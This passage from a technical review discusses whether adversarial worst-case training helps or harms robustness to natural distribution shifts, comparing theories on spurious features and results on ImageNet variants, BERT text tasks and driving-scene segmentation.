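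$$\Big(1-\frac2\pi\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\Big)^2.$$

An attack can move the prediction by at most $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$. Ordinary training minimises only $\sigma_\theta$ and puts all the weight on core features. Worst-case training also penalises a large $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, and using spurious features can help reduce it.

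For example, suppose one core feature equals the answer and one spurious feature always equals the core feature in the source. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and a model that puts 0.5 on each feature are both perfect on the source. If the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of about 0.17 on it contributes as much to the prediction as 0.5 did. The table shows how far an attack of size 1 can move each prediction.

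| What the attack limits | Core only | Split equally | Split, spurious feature three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Straight-line distance | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Change to each feature separately | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Under the first two limits, an attacker must divide a fixed budget between the features, so splitting the weight protects the model. Under a separate limit on each feature, changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the other, and splitting helps only if the spurious feature has a larger scale. Moayeri and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features.

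ADA might create the same incentive because it also penalises straight-line distance, though between a network's features. Moayeri and colleagues did not test ADA. Their theory also requires core and spurious features to occupy separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of an object and its background but not of an object's shape and colour. The formula describes the expected loss, not the result of training on a finite sample.

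### Do the theories conflict?

The same model can satisfy both theories. In the example, suppose both features equal 1, so the right answer is 1. If a shift moves the pair of features by a straight-line distance of at most 0.1, the core-only model's prediction changes by up to 0.1 and the split model's by up to about 0.07, so the split model is safer, as Yi and colleagues would predict. If a new domain instead makes the spurious feature −1, the core-only model still answers 1, but the split model answers 0. That shift has size 2, far outside the region where the split model is robust.

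Yi and colleagues' argument concerns shifts that keep pictures close to the source, while Moayeri and colleagues consider shifts that break a correlation. In photographs, breaking a correlation often means replacing the whole background, which changes the pixels greatly. The two theories would conflict only if a network had nearly zero worst-case loss over a radius large enough to include new backgrounds.

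### What happens on natural photographs

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with an ℓ2 limit on the perturbations and half with an ℓ∞ limit. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the researchers divided accuracy on each shifted dataset by accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, this ratio was about the same as for normally trained networks, so adversarial training did not make these networks more robust to corruptions. On ObjectNet, the ratio was lower, so adversarial training increased the relative drop in accuracy on natural photographs.

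The division doesn't fully remove the effect of lower accuracy. With the largest straight-line limit, a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy falls from 75.8% to 56.1%, and a weaker network might lose a larger share of its accuracy on ObjectNet for other reasons. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so its scores alone can't show that backgrounds are the cause.

Tests that change only the background are more specific. ImageNet-9 places objects on backgrounds from their own class or from a random one. When the backgrounds became random, nine of ten networks with a straight-line limit lost more accuracy than ordinary networks, compared with five of ten with a per-pixel limit. Waterbirds pastes land birds and water birds onto land and water scenes. Reversing the usual pairing hurt all ten networks with a straight-line limit more than ordinary networks, compared with six of ten with a per-pixel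 limit. The difference between the two limits fits the theory, but the theory does not explain why some wider networks with a per-pixel limit relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did.

Kireev and colleagues, citing Taori and colleagues (2020), note that improvements on artificial shifts do not necessarily transfer to real ones, which is consistent with the different results on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. But they also cite a case where robustness to artificial blur helped with photographs that were blurred when taken.

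AdvProp's gains on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are compatible with the ObjectNet results. Moayeri and colleagues trained their networks only on altered images, while AdvProp also trains on clean images, with separate normalization statistics for them, and slightly improves clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues did not test AdvProp on ObjectNet or on images with replaced backgrounds, so it might still increase reliance on backgrounds while helping with other kinds of difficulty.

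### Text classifiers

Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model pretrained on a large collection of text, and tested it on text from other sources. The shifts are natural because people wrote or spoke all of the test text. The search changes the lists of numbers that represent words, so an altered example usually matches no actual sentence and nobody can check its label by reading it. The figures are percent accuracies on the new source.

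| Training text | Test text | Ordinary | Worst case, straight-line limit | Worst case, limit on each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expert film reviews | Long amateur film reviews | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Long amateur film reviews | Short expert film reviews | 87.0 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Telephone conversations | Letters | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Telephone conversations | Face-to-face conversations | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

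The first two rows show results for judging whether a review is positive, and the others for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gains of one to two points are small but consistent. Results are mixed on a third task, judging how similar two sentences are. For models trained on video captions and tested on image captions, the correlation with human scores was 84.1 (out of 100) without the search and slightly lower with it. For models trained on headlines and tested on other news text, the search raised the correlation from 62.1 to as much as 67.7.

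### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Pretraining may reduce how much a worst-case search can add. Yi and colleagues found that small worst-case changes disturb BERT's internal features less than those of an untrained copy, and disturb the features of RoBERTa, which was trained longer on more text, even less. The search still helped when they fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after ordinary ImageNet pretraining. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 69.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 73.9% with worst-case changes that were limited at each pixel. But a ResNet-34 is small by current standards and the test used corruptions, so the result is weak evidence about whether large image-text models would gain on natural shifts.

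For driving scenes, the choice of pretrained model now matters far more than the search for worst-case augmentations. Schwonberg and Gottschalk compare methods that train on scenes from a computer game and then label real street photographs. Scores are mean intersection over union, averaged over three real test sets.

| Method | Pretrained network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AdvStyle, worst-case colours | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 37.3 |
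| CSDS, style transfer from ImageNet photos | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 48.0 |
| VLTSeg, simple fine-tuning of all weights | Large image-text model | 63.2 |
| SoRA, fine-tuning of selected components | Large image model (DINOv2) | 68.3 |

Simple fine-tuning of a large image-text model beats AdvStyle by 26 points. The networks differ in size and design as well as pretraining data, so the gap cannot be attributed to pretraining alone. The large models' pretraining data may also include similar street photographs.

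According to Schwonberg and Gottschalk, methods built on these large models have so far worked only on features, not on the input images, so their survey includes no test of whether a search like AdvStyle's still helps a large pretrained model. STAR, from Heidari and Guo, also uses CLIP without a worst-case search. It shifts the source features so that their mean matches CLIP's text embedding of a description of the target domain, then keeps only the directions in which the shifted features vary most. It also trains the classifier's features to match CLIP's. Heidari and Guo still consider generating augmented images that differ in domain but keep their meaning an open challenge.

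Natural shifts also occur in medical imaging, where the stakes are high. Moayeri and colleagues cite systems for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on marks specific to one hospital and did poorly at others, but their experiments include no medical images. Their theory is a reason for caution in this setting, because worst-case training could make a classifier rely more on a hospital mark that predicts the diagnosis in the source data.
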